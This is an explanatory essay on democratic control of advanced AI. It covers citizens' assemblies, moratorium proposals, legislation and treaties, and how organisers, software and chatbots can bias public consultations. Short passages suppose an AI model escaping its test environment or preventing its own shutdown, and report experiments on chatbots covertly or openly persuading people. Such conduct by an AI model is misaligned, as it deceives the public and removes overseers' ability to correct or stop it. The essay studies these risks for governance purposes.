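An assembly would also need a clearer question than "how fast?" In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang argues that language translation should keep accelerating, while the computing power that would go into systems "even further beyond our understanding than rockets" should go to areas known to be safe. Distinguishing between kinds of AI in this way makes the assembly's task more realistic, but somebody has to decide which systems are too poorly understood to accelerate.

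### Landemore's global consultation

A month earlier, Landemore had published a separate plan of her own. The best approach, she writes, would be in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly and ideally combined with local referendums. This is the idea behind Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Because time may be short, she now proposes three stages:

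1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. This produces a draft within months.
2. People discuss and correct the draft online, in real time, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, probably convened by the United Nations, can then ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

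Landemore compares the result's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce the result, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and violating it would damage a country's reputation. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable arrangements for chips or computing power.

The effect of the penalties would depend heavily on who joined. A coalition without the United States would have trouble denying chips to American companies, although Taiwan and the Netherlands have some leverage because Taiwan's chips and the Netherlands' chipmaking machines are very hard to replace. This kind of pressure is also slow, as the comparison with human rights shows. Landemore accepts that many signatories violate the declaration daily and that its influence grew over decades, which is a long time if superintelligence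 could arrive within years.

Organising public deliberation across many countries is less of an obstacle. In 2022 Meta held online small-group discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. In March 2025 organisers were setting up a standing Global Citizens' Assembly, which would work on climate first (Patel and Wilson, 2025, *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*). The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make such deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. None of these projects has the authority to order a company to stop building AI.

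### Public approval before building

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alex Pascal, a former White House adviser, think the public should first decide whether it wants artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. They define AGI roughly as a system that performs any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. In *AGI and Democracy*, they ask for "a democratic greenlight, not just guardrails". A rule about safety testing, for example, would govern how companies build AGI without giving the public a say in whether they build it.

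They have a reason for this that would hold even if AI stayed under human control. If an obedient AGI were better than people at governing, societies would be tempted to let it run more and more institutions, and eventually to let it choose their priorities. People could give up self-government without ever voting to. Passing every safety test would therefore not settle whether a democracy should want an AGI.

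If the public did approve, Lazar and Pascal would want strong oversight of private companies and a publicly funded alternative that worked only in the public interest. But they don't say whether approval would take a referendum, an election or an act of parliament, or what democracies should do if an authoritarian country went ahead.

Societies chose to slow or stop human cloning, which shows that people can refuse something scientists might be able to do. But cloning was an easier case than AGI, because few businesses stood to make money from cloned babies and no army expected to lose a war without them. Companies and governments expect AGI to bring both profit and military power.

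In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called in its *Statement on Superintelligence* for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The statement had over 133,000 signatories, including leading AI researchers, according to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026). Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026.

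The one-sentence statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in" or specify which public has to agree. Polls are one possible measure, but Hendrix found that the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77% across five differently worded polls. Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls provide "only broad indicators" of how people might judge a proposal. A referendum would be clearer, but a vote in California or even the whole United States could hardly give consent for India.

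The two conditions also give the public less power than the phrase suggests. Both have to be met, so the public could keep the prohibition in place but couldn't lift it without the scientists' agreement. The statement doesn't require a public vote before the prohibition begins, either. The proposal is therefore closer to a safety rule with a public veto than to full democratic control.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, replied that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. He also feared that the work of establishing that superintelligence was safe would fall to a consortium of governments with a monopoly on the technology, which could be more dangerous than competition between companies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

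Ball is right that the statement isn't a draft law, but a short statement can still show that people who disagree about the details want the same general outcome. His question about who does the research is harder to answer. Researchers can learn a lot about safety from weaker systems, but at some point somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to build a stronger one, and the statement doesn't specify who.

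### Leaving the decision to legislatures

Elected legislatures already have the power to make rules that companies must obey. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would use this power in several ways:

- Companies developing frontier AI would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies.
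- The government could block a training run that it considered too risky.
- A company that had built a much stronger model would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause. Under his plan, companies could continue unless the government stopped them, whereas Lazar and Pascal want them to wait until the public has agreed. This difference matters most when the public hasn't decided, for example because the legislature is deadlocked. Companies could then keep building within the existing rules under Amodei's plan, but would have to wait under Lazar and Pascal's proposal.

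The power to block training would be a large change from the voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed in September. Regulators would answer to elected politicians, but they would need technical information from the companies they were supposed to restrain. Placing evaluators inside the companies would reduce this problem if somebody other than the companies chose and paid them. Critics also suspect regulatory capture, because the plan comes from the head of one of those companies.

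A national law has little effect on companies abroad. Dickens thinks slowing AI down requires a binding international treaty. The parties would monitor the chips used for training and have some way to stop a country that broke the agreement, possibly a remote off switch for its data centres. His plan is the clearest about what happens if a member cheats, but a government would have to let its rivals turn off some of its most valuable equipment.

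| Proposal | Who decides | What binds the companies | If one country refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide assembly (Landemore and Tang) | People who represent the world's population | Each side can see that its rivals are keeping to the agreed pace | The others have less reason to hold back |
| Global consultation (Landemore) | The public, through chatbots, discussions and assemblies | Reputation and pressure from governments | It may lose access to shared research, chips and computing power |
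| Prior approval (Lazar and Pascal) | The public in democracies | Left open | Left open |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Scientists and the public must both agree to lift a ban | A prohibition whose legal form is left open | Left open |
| Amodei's legislation | Elected legislators and a regulator | National law | The law doesn't cover companies that operate only there |
| Treaty (Dickens) | Governments | Treaty rules, chip monitoring and forced shutdowns | Members can shut down a member that cheats, but a country outside the treaty hasn't agreed to this |

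### What France did with its climate assembly

A government can promise in advance to act on an assembly's decisions, as France did with its Citizens' Convention on Climate. After the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 people chosen by lot how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly as regulations.

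The members met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. Macron accepted 146. He turned down a 4% levy on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways, and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

By that count he accepted 98%. But ministers and parliament then weakened many of the proposals he had accepted. The members wanted to end domestic flights on routes that a train could cover in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours. They proposed a tax on cars heavier than 1,400 kilograms, and the government set the threshold at 1,800. Macron also promised a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, but it never took place because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording.

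In February 2021 the members met again and gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken up their proposals.

The convention's members had a strong interest in seeing their own work adopted, so their grade isn't neutral. Parliament also had a legitimate role, since voters had elected its members, who had not promised to pass the proposals unchanged. The convention did influence a major climate law in 2021, which is much more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's participants achieved. Still, "without filter" meant very little because nobody could enforce it.

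Macron had made a promise on behalf of institutions he didn't fully control. A president who promised to obey an assembly on AI would have the same problem unless the legislature agreed beforehand either to vote on the unaltered recommendations or to let them take effect if it didn't reject them by a deadline. Even then, a later legislature could repeal the law. A worldwide assembly would have nearly 200 governments to persuade.

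The government had also already set the 40% target, so the French members decided only how to reach it. A government could likewise ask an assembly how to build superintelligence responsibly without asking whether to build it.

### Do people know enough to decide?

An obvious objection is that most people don't understand how AI systems work. Even some experts who have spent their careers on the subject disagree about the danger. A group of citizens might side with whichever speaker was most confident, or ban something harmless because it sounded frightening.

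*What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* argues that an assembly is well suited to deciding which values matter and how much risk society should accept, and to judging afterwards whether officials acted properly. It is poorly suited to working out why a system has just failed, which takes specialised knowledge, has to happen quickly and may involve dangerous information. The essay's example of work that suits an assembly is the French convention, whose members turned an emissions target into policies while considering who would bear the costs.

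This division between value judgements and technical questions is sensible, but the decision to build superintelligence involves both. Suppose an assembly decides that a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe is acceptable. One expert says that the next system is well below that level, and another says that it is a thousand times above it. If nobody can measure the risk well enough to show who is right, the members have to decide whom to believe or who should carry the burden of proof. They could reasonably make the value judgement that builders must prove the risk is acceptable, which would probably stop the project.

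More training would help. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. The council would choose among model constitutions, so it wouldn't control development, but the same training could prepare people for harder questions. Experts from government and industry would put together the briefing materials, so the companies would help teach the people who judge them. The companies' critics should have an equal part in putting together the materials.

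Legislators aren't AI experts either, and they vote on nuclear power and medicines after hearing from specialists. The public's lack of expertise is a good reason to give an assembly expert staff and plenty of time, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to company executives. Executives know more about the technology, but they have no special authority on how much risk other people should bear.

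### Is deliberation too slow?

The average citizens' assembly in the OECD's study took 47 weeks. By the time an assembly had recruited members, heard evidence and voted, companies could have trained and released new models, and the evidence might be out of date. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is less than a third of that time.

A four-day citizens' jury could fit into such a wait if organisers had recruited its members beforehand. But the jurors would have much less time to learn, and they would have to consider whether a company should use its new model to build a stronger one, which is a harder question than most juries get.

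*What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* suggests that assembly members set the limits of emergency action before an emergency occurs. They might decide, for example, that officials can halt training for 30 days if a model escapes its test environment, but can't use the emergency to seize the model for the military. Officials could then act within hours without making up their own mandate. But an assembly can't foresee every emergency.

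Landemore proposes starting with the fastest stage and letting slower ones correct it. The first stage would rely on the same companies whose future it concerned, and she acknowledges that the models aren't neutral. She cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 frontier models, which found that their answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey. If such models summarised the world's answers, minority views could disappear from the draft before any human discussion began. Breaking the results down by region, as she suggests, would help only if the models summarised each region's views accurately.

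DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* suggests that deliberation may be a way to intentionally slow things down enough to make a legitimate decision. For people who think AI development is too fast, this delay is part of the reason to deliberate.

Whether slowness is a problem therefore depends on what companies may do while the assembly deliberates. A 47-week assembly may end up deciding about a system that already exists if companies can keep building it. Making them wait would give the assembly the time it needs, but it would also let anyone who wants to stop development do so by prolonging the discussion. A deadline for the verdict would limit this, as long as the law also specified what happens if the assembly misses it.

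### Who would enforce the decision?

A state can enforce a decision against companies in its own territory by fining them, refusing them permission to train a model, or cutting off a data centre's electricity. The French case suggests that a lack of political will is a more likely obstacle than a lack of enforcement power, because a government that dislikes an assembly's verdict can usually find a way around it.

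Enforcement between countries is much harder. An assembly has no police, and a powerful government can ignore its decisions. Supporters of a worldwide assembly can reply that most treaties have no police either, and that countries often comply because they benefit when others do too. As in the stag hunt, this works only if governments prefer a joint slowdown and can detect cheating.

An assembly can also put domestic pressure on governments. If a representative group of Americans and a representative group of Chinese citizens both asked for a slowdown, either government would find it harder to claim that its people wanted a race. This pressure would be much weaker in China, where voters can't remove the leadership. It might also fade once the members went home. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research should pay less attention to temporary assemblies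 and more to enduring democratic publics. A union or a party can keep pressing for a decision years after an assembly has closed.

A superintelligent system might not obey anyone's decision. Rost argues that theories of good government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar thinking ability. People must be able to follow the reasons for a decision, notice when someone abuses power, and judge an authority by its record. Rost examines a superintelligent system with limited governing powers and finds that it fails four of six tests. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, which concern the limits of the system's role and its resilience under stress. The other two are that citizens couldn't follow the system's reasons or effectively contest its power, and Rost thinks these need new political theory.

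Rost's analysis concerns an AI system that governs, so it doesn't apply directly to one that only does research for a company. But its requirement that people be able to shut the system down applies more widely. Engineers have to guarantee this technically, because a legal right to shut the system down is useless if the system can prevent it. Lazar and Pascal add that people often fail to use the controls they have. They cite decades of research on automation, where relying on humans to step in at critical moments has repeatedly gone wrong.

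Even if a superintelligence obeyed its owners, Dickens argues, people would keep their civil liberties only if whoever controlled it allowed them to. A company or government in that position might ignore a court order or an election result as easily as an assembly's recommendation.

The public has much more power over a superintelligence before anyone builds it than afterwards. Regulators can inspect a data centre and refuse to let a training run begin while people still control the machines. Enforcing a vote to withdraw a finished superintelligence would require the cooperation of its owners, and possibly of the system itself.

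## At what points can an agenda enter a consultation?

In a public consultation on advanced AI, somebody has to write the question, list the options, invite people, brief them, run the discussion, count the votes, summarise the result and act on it. An organiser can bias the outcome at each of these steps, often without meaning to. Experiments have measured some of these effects, which vary widely in size.

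### The question

In 1940 American pollsters asked one group whether the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, and a similar group whether it should "allow" them. Donald Rugg, who published the results in 1941, found that 46% would forbid the speeches but 62% would not allow them. Forbidding speeches and not allowing them have the same legal effect, but "forbid" sounds harsher, so some people who dislike both the speeches and censorship answer no to either question.

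Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence would therefore do better to ask whether the government should "allow" companies to build it, and opponents to ask whether the government should "forbid" it. A 16-point gap between the two wordings can turn a minority into a majority, but it can't explain a result like the 88% of British respondents who wanted AI companies to license everything they train on.

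The choice of subject can matter more than the wording of the questions. Canada's government, for example, asked how to spread AI but not whether to. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes an old objection from sociologists that pollsters partly create public opinion by demanding answers to a question that someone chose to frame in a particular way.

### The options

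Suppose 100 members of an assembly are choosing between a pause in AI development, regulated development and unrestricted development. They rank the options like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Pause | Regulated | Unrestricted |
| 33 | Regulated | Unrestricted | Pause |
| 33 | Unrestricted | Pause | Regulated |

A pause beats regulated development by 67 to 33, and regulated development beats unrestricted development by the same margin, but unrestricted development beats a pause by 66 to 34. The result is a Condorcet cycle, in which every option loses to another, here by about two to one.

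Now suppose the organiser holds two votes in a row. Two options compete, and the winner faces the remaining one.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause against regulated | Pause, 67 to 33 | Pause against unrestricted | Unrestricted, 66 to 34 |
| Regulated against unrestricted | Regulated, 67 to 33 | Regulated against pause | Pause, 67 to 33 |
| Unrestricted against pause | Unrestricted, 66 to 34 | Unrestricted against regulated | Regulated, 67 to 33 |

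The option that enters last always wins, so the organiser can get any of the three by choosing the order, without miscounting a vote. Each time, the organiser can announce that about two-thirds of members supported the result.

Even if members try to protect themselves by thinking ahead, an organiser who expects this can still get any of the three outcomes by choosing which vote comes first. If the first vote is between a pause and regulated development, the 34 people who want a pause can see that it would go on to lose to unrestricted development, which they like least. They therefore do better to vote for regulated development, which then wins both votes. The same foresight changes the other two rows. Starting with regulated against unrestricted now produces unrestricted development, and starting with unrestricted against pause produces a pause.

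In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a much more general result. Policies usually differ in more than one way, for example in how strict the rules are and how many companies they cover. With two or more such dimensions, there is rarely an option that would beat every other in a majority vote. When there is none, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, provided people vote at each step for the one they prefer. An organiser who could schedule unlimited votes could in theory lead an assembly to any policy, though in practice the members would probably get suspicious.

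Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to vote on which aircraft to own. They arranged the order of the questions so that the club would choose the fleet they wanted, and it did. They discuss what such power means for group decisions in *Agenda Influence and its Implications*. A follow-up study, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), concluded that it appears possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone in some circumstances, though nobody yet knew how wide a range. This matters because sequential voting is common. *No Way Out* (2025) lists legislatures, academic committees, international negotiations and boardrooms among the places that use it.

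The cycle in the example depends on the 33 people who prefer both extremes to the middle. Someone could hold that view, perhaps because they think regulation would entrench the biggest companies, but a third of an assembly probably wouldn't. If those 33 put regulated development second, it would beat each of the other options by about two to one, whatever the order of the votes. Cycles can't arise when everyone sees the options as points on a line from strict to lax and prefers those nearer to their own position.

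More simply, an organiser can change the result by leaving an option out, even without a cycle. With the revised rankings, unrestricted development beats a pause by 66 to 34 if those are the only two options on the ballot, although 67 members would rather have regulated development. Britain's copyright consultation avoided this by listing four options, including the existing law.

Participants write most of the statements on Polis, the opinion-mapping software, so organisers have less control over the options, though they still have some. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that organisers typically wrote 23 statements before opening a conversation, and in 61% of conversations they added more later. Moderators rejected about 45% of all statements participants submitted, although the share in a typical conversation was much lower.

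A moderator with an agenda could use that power to remove unwelcome opinions, though there is some evidence that most moderators didn't. Gelauff looked at rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes and found that participants had skipped them unusually often but had not disagreed with them significantly more than with comparable statements. This is consistent with moderators removing statements because they were confusing. It doesn't rule out bias against statements that moderators rejected before anyone else saw them, and Polis doesn't tell people when their statements are rejected.

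### Recruitment

Suppose half the population worries about AI and half doesn't, and worried people are twice as likely to accept an invitation to an assembly. Two-thirds of those who accept will be worried. Matching the panel to the population by age, gender and region will correct this only as far as worry is correlated with those traits. The imbalance can arise without anyone intending it, because people who care about a subject have more reason to give up their weekends for it.

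Organisers can reduce the problem by asking about attitudes on the sign-up form and balancing the panel on those as well. Climate Assembly UK did this in 2020, selecting members partly by how concerned they were about climate change. But somebody then has to decide which attitudes to balance. An AI assembly could match the public on fear of extinction and still heavily over-represent people who use chatbots at work.

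A large sample doesn't correct for bias in who is asked or who replies. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would win the presidential election with 57% of the vote, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 61%. The magazine had drawn many of its addresses from lists of car owners and telephone subscribers, and Landon's supporters were also more likely to reply. George Gallup predicted the winner correctly from a far smaller sample.

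Consultations on AI often recruit even more loosely. In December 2024 the Taiwanese civic project vTaiwan held a workshop on AI regulation with 44 people who, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), were self-selected. Another 104 people, who had also chosen to take part, voted online beforehand and helped set the agenda, because the workshop discussed statements that had divided them.

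The mix of people on a panel also affects how they talk to one another. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, review several experiments in which participants shifted towards the view of their group, so a lopsided panel could become more lopsided as it deliberated. They also cite a study by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker in which women had much less of a voice than men unless the group had many women, or had few but had to decide unanimously. A panel can therefore match the population while some of its members have little influence.

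Deliberation does not always push like-minded groups to extremes. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, a laboratory experiment with 216 people, participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. The researchers made some groups like-minded and others mixed. Deliberation made decisions more moderate in both kinds of group, moving them towards a fair split. Sharing money is a simpler problem than regulating AI, and most people already have some idea of what a fair split is, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a skewed panel will end up at an extreme.

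### Briefing materials and experts

Most members of an assembly on AI know little about the subject when they arrive, so they depend on the readings and speakers the organisers choose. Organisers can influence members without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to include and how to describe them.

The best-known demonstration that wording can change people's choices comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In 1981 they asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. When told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% of another group who were told that 400 people would die under it. Later replications generally found a smaller effect in the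 same direction. A briefing on AI could similarly describe a safety filter as catching 90% of dangerous requests or as letting one in ten through.

A recent experiment came closer to testing a slanted briefing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. The chatbot presented social media positively to some participants and gave the rest a balanced account of the pros and cons. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 57th. Three weeks later, 0.101 standard deviations of that shift remained.

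That is a modest effect from a single discussion, and a citizens' assembly has safeguards that a lone chatbot user doesn't. Members can question the experts and discuss the evidence with each other, and they normally hear from the other side. But an assembly also lasts for weeks, and if every document has the same slant, members may have nothing to compare it with. The experiment can't show whether the safeguards would outweigh the effect of longer exposure to a slant.

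### Facilitation

A moderator decides who speaks next, when to move on and how to restate what somebody said. Spada and Vreeland tested what happens when moderators also push for an outcome. In 2007 they let 107 students in a political science class decide their own course requirements. The students discussed the options in groups of about five and then cast binding votes, without knowing they were in an experiment. The researchers randomly assigned some groups a moderator who stayed neutral and others one who argued briefly for one option.

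The students had to choose between writing three short papers and writing one short paper plus a final paper. In the neutral groups, 83% voted for the three short papers. Moderators who argued for that option raised support for it by 14 percentage points, while those who argued for the alternative raised its support by 20.5 points. On a second question, about exams, moderators who argued for the unpopular option reduced support for the popular one by 19.8 points.

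These are large effects, although neither push would have overturned the majority. The setting probably made them larger, since students may defer to a moderator who seems to know about university courses. Spada and Vreeland cite a later laboratory study in which moderators with more expertise had more influence. Their own experiment can't separate the effect of the moderator's endorsement from the effect of the argument that came with it.

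Professional facilitators of deliberative polls and citizens' juries are supposed to keep their opinions to themselves. In other consultations, moderators often have a stake in the result. One researcher saw moderators in Porto Alegre, Brazil, interrupt, shout at and even threaten people who were deciding on the city's budget.

Facilitators can also influence what a group concludes. In São Tomé and Príncipe, organisers of a national discussion on economic priorities chose moderators at random from civil society leaders and public officials. Differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in the groups' conclusions, and a group's answers tended to resemble its moderator's preferences.

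On Polis, software does part of this job by choosing which statement each participant sees next. Gelauff worked out from the code that the intended formula favours statements that people agree with. It estimates the share who agree as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2), then squares the estimate. After ten votes, the estimate is 11/12 for a statement that everyone supports and 1/12 for one that everyone rejects, so squaring makes the first 121 times as likely to come up, if nothing else differs. A few early skips can also make a new statement unlikely to come up for a long time. Unpopular opinions therefore get fewer chances to find supporters, though the designers presumably wanted to spare people a stream of bad suggestions.

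### The counting rule

Polis also needs a rule for which statements count as common ground. Suppose it has sorted participants into two groups, with 80% in group A and 20% in group B. Let p_A and p_B be the share of each group that agrees with a statement. A simple count gives 0.8p_A + 0.2p_B, while Polis multiplies the shares from every group, which here gives p_A × p_B.

Some organisers use another rule and rank statements by the lower of the two shares. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process that does this. The three rules can produce three different rankings:

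| Statement | Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Simple count | Shares multiplied | Lower share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 60% | 88% | 0.57 | 60% |
| Y | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | 80% |
| Z | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 | 70% |

Statement X wins on a simple count. Y wins if the organiser either multiplies the shares or compares only the lower share, but these two rules disagree about whether X or Z comes second. Organisers who publish only the top one or two statements could therefore change the result by changing the rule. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) compared multiplying the shares with using the lower share on real Polis data and found that they usually give similar results.

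Multiplying the groups' shares of support protects small groups from large ones. Suppose 800 of 1,000 participants are in group A and 200 are in group B. One extra supporter raises the share in group A by an eighth of a percentage point and in group B by half a point. When the two shares are equal, a vote in the small group therefore counts about four times as much. *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, presents the rule as a defence against the "tyranny of the majority".

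Because the rule multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, a small group can block what nearly everyone else wants. If group A makes up 80% of participants, a statement that all of group A and 30% of group B support has 86% agreement overall but scores only 0.30. A statement that 60% of each group supports scores higher, at 0.36. If group B consisted mainly of people who work for AI companies, a popular demand that companies pay for the damage their models cause could drop out of the results. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that one small group can have this effect. The rule is suitable for finding statements that few people object to, but it is a poor way to settle a conflict in which one side has to lose.

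*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found that very ambiguous proposals failed to win over opponents, who couldn't tell what the proposals would mean in practice, and also made supporters less enthusiastic.

The score also depends on how the software divides people into groups. Suppose a statement has 90% support in one group and 75% in another, so it scores 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. That puts it ahead of statement Y, which has 80% support in each group and scores 0.64. Now suppose the votes stay the same but the software splits the second group into equal halves, in which support for the first statement is 100% and 50%. Its score falls to 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.45. Y, with 80% support in all three groups, scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and moves ahead.

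Gelauff recalculated the number of groups in 112 Polis conversations from the final votes and got a different number from Polis in 42 of them, usually a higher one. Polis builds each grouping on the previous one as votes arrive, so the result depends partly on the order in which people voted. Neither number is necessarily right. Because Polis must report at least two groups, its results will normally show a divided public even when the divisions are slight.

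### The summary

Few ministers or executives will read thousands of comments, so whoever writes the summary decides what they learn. Canada's government softened some of what respondents had asked for when it summarised their answers. Even a writer who doesn't want to soften anything has to choose between the most popular opinions, the ones that best represent each group, and the unusual ones nobody else had thought of.

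*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) turns such aims into measures that a computer can calculate. One is whether the summary includes at least one opinion that every political group can accept. Another is how many of the opinions repeat each other. If a summary has room for five opinions, five versions of "test AI before release" might score very well on consensus but would leave out everything else that people said.

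Participants can tell the difference between ways of summarising a discussion, at least to some extent. Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which a nationally representative sample compared summaries of an online discussion and felt better represented by one that used methods from social choice theory than by the one from Polis.

It is harder to measure whether people are represented accurately than whether they feel represented. Reber points out that researchers know much better how to judge a translation than how to judge a synthesis of a political debate. One partial solution is to make each sentence traceable to participants' responses. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* describes a process in which the language model GPT-4 drafts policy clauses from responses that appealed across groups. The process then scores each clause by multiplying how strongly a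 participant's response supports it by the cross-group agreement with that response, so support of 0.8 and agreement of 0.6 give a score of 0.48. A reader can look up the response and see whether the clause goes beyond it, but the score doesn't show whether an important response never became a clause.

### The use of the result

A sponsor can run every earlier step fairly and still choose which results to publish. Suppose the public is evenly split on a pause, and a campaign group commissions three independent polls. Each has about an even chance of showing a small majority for a pause, so the chance that at least one does is about 1 − (1/2)³, or seven in eight. If the group publishes only that poll, readers will wrongly conclude that most people support a pause, even though the poll itself was conducted fairly.

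After seeing a result, sponsors also decide how much weight to give it, as British ministers could with the copyright responses. Revel and Pénigaud warn against using AI-assisted consultations to justify a political decision after the fact. They think a group has no single will that can be measured, and that there are only more or less reasonable accounts of what people want. They would use these accounts as guidance, not as binding decisions.

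That is a sensible warning about software, but it is a problem for democratic control, because a sponsor can ignore a non-binding result.

### AI as a mediator

AI systems can now do much of the briefing, facilitation, counting and summarising. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built one called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that political decisions gain legitimacy from free and reasoned discussion. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in the journal *Science* in 2024. It works roughly like this:

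1. About five people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common position.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule.
4. The participants read the leading statement and write criticisms of it.
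5. The system drafts and ranks revised statements in the light of those criticisms, and the participants judge the result.

In one experiment, a member of each group also acted as mediator and wrote a statement. Participants preferred the machine's version 56% of the time, and external judges rated the machine's statements clearer and fairer. In the wider study of more than 5,000 people, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements included dissenting views while following the majority.

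The experiment shows that AI can draft a fair statement quickly, which would help an organiser with thousands of small groups. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so a trained facilitator might do as well as the AI or better.

This kind of method also concentrates several entry points in one system. Revel and Pénigaud observe that its language models both write the collective statements and predict the preferences that decide among them. If the drafting model were biased towards regulation, all of its drafts might be too, and even a perfect vote would only pick the best of them. Participants can read the statement and object, which is a real safeguard, but they may not notice an idea that is missing from every draft, particularly if they never had it themselves.

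### Covert steering by a chatbot

A company could also try to influence people without telling them. Velez and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They built a chatbot with web search and the other usual features, and participants spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was instructed to do this only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs.

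The covert effort moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, that was about one percentage point, too small to distinguish from no change. Some of the participants whose chatbot had never pushed a view then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position. That moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on the same question.

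Much of the difference arose because the covert group had little exposure to the subject. Four in ten people in that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters about the economy. Those who did see it usually got a sentence or two. But low exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. The estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who received at least one covert argument because of the experiment.

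Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased than other participants rated theirs, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company can't easily persuade people both effectively and secretly just by changing a chatbot's instructions.

This is reassuring about everyday chatbots, but less so about consultations. Someone who joins a consultation on AI has agreed to talk about AI, so the chatbot doesn't need to wait for the topic to come up. The slanted discussion of social media is therefore the closer comparison, and it had about five times the effect of the covert campaign. A chatbot that asked hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, as Landemore proposes, would have the kind of focused conversation that makes persuasion work.

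An AI facilitator might also be more persuasive than a human one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI's advantage seemed to come mainly from producing more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Organisers who gave both sides of a debate equal time might therefore still favour one side if only that side used AI.

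### What an outsider can detect afterwards

Whether critics can prove that an organiser tilted a consultation depends mostly on what records survive.

| Entry point | What an outsider can check | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The wording, and whether a new sample answers differently when it changes | Questions that the sponsor considered and dropped |
| Options | Missing options, and cycles if members ranked every option | Cycles, if members only voted on successive pairs |
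| Recruitment | Whether the panel matches the population by age, region and so on | The opinions of people who declined |
| Briefing and experts | The documents and the list of speakers | Private conversations, and experts whom nobody invited |
| Facilitation | Differences between groups, if organisers assigned moderators at random | Tone, interruptions and who got to speak, without recordings |
| Counting rule | Whether another rule changes the winner, if the individual votes are public | How the software reached its groups |
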